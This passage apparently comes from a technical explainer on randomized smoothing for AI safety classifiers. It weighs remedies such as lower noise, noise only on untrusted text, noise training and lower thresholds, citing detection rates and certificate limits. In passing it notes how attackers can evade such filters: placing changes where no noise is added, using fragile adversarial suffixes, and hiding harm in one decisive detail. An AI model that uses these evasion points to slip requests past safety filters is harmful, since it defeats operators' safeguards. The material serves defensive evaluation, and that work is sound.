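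These results are good evidence that redundancy can let a classifier lose little accuracy under smoothing, but weak evidence that smoothing stops attackers. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's code without changing what it does, and the unsmoothed classifier still detected 99.80% of it. The large differences in the table come from tests with random noise similar to the training noise. They also don't report how the noise-trained classifier does without the vote, so the improvement could come mostly from the training.

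The certificate is also flawed because it uses the Gaussian formula, which requires noise on every coordinate, while the feature-based version adds Gaussian noise to only a tenth of the features that remain in each copy. In most copies, an attacker's tiny change to one feature stays unchanged, and a classifier built from decision trees can react to it.

Safety filters can't rely on the redundancy that helped here, because whoever writes a request can leave out a second phrase that would give away its purpose. A long harmful answer from the main model probably contains more repeated evidence than a one-line prompt. An output classifier might therefore tolerate more noise than an input classifier, as long as it doesn't dilute a short harmful passage by averaging over the whole text.

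### What each remedy costs

An operator can reduce the loss in several ways, but each has its own drawback:

| Remedy | What improves | Error that increases |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | Recognition of plain harmful requests and of harmless exceptions | Missed attacks |
| Noise only on untrusted text | Recognition of whatever the noise leaves alone | Missed attacks in the text without noise |
| Training on noise | Accuracy on noisy copies | Missed harm or false alarms, depending on the training examples |
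| Lower threshold for "unsafe" | Detection of plain and attacked requests | False alarms |

Reducing the noise level β from 0.25 to 0.1 raised LLaVA-Guard's detection rate from 32% to 76% when the noise covered the whole text. It also lowers the maximum number of replaced tokens that masking can certify, from 7 to 4 at the threshold of 4.6×10⁻⁵. The weaker noise may still be enough against a suffix that breaks easily.

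Restricting the noise to untrusted text had the largest effect in these measurements, raising detection from 4% to 89%. This suits systems where the operator wrote part of the input, such as fixed instructions followed by a document from the internet. It is less useful for a user's own prompt, because attackers will put their changes wherever the filter adds no noise.

Training on noise helps a classifier handle damaged text, but neither the classifier nor a denoiser can recover a decisive word that a mask has hidden. The classifier learns to give sentences with such a gap whichever label is more common for them in the training data, so it misses harmful sentences if most are harmless and raises false alarms if most are harmful.

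Training on more noisy versions of each picture doesn't reliably help either. Mohapatra and colleagues found that at σ = 1.0, using ten noisy versions instead of one raised accuracy on the worst category from 22% to 28%, but using 50 lowered it to 3%.

A lower threshold can catch harmful requests that no longer get a majority of "unsafe" votes but still get more than harmless ones. In the example with a quarter of the tokens masked, a threshold of 30% would flag the harmful request at 42% and pass the question about Python at 19%. With half of the tokens masked, the harmless question gets more "unsafe" votes than the harmful request, so lowering the threshold only adds false alarms. An operator should compare the vote shares of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts before choosing a threshold.

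All four remedies can be supplemented by running the original classifier on the unaltered text and blocking the input if either classifier flags it. The combined filter then flags every plain request that was flagged before smoothing, and every certificate for an "unsafe" verdict remains valid. An attacker can still disguise a request whose harm depends on one fragile detail as easily as before, because only the original classifier flags it. The combined false alarm rate is at least the higher of the two separate rates and at most their sum.
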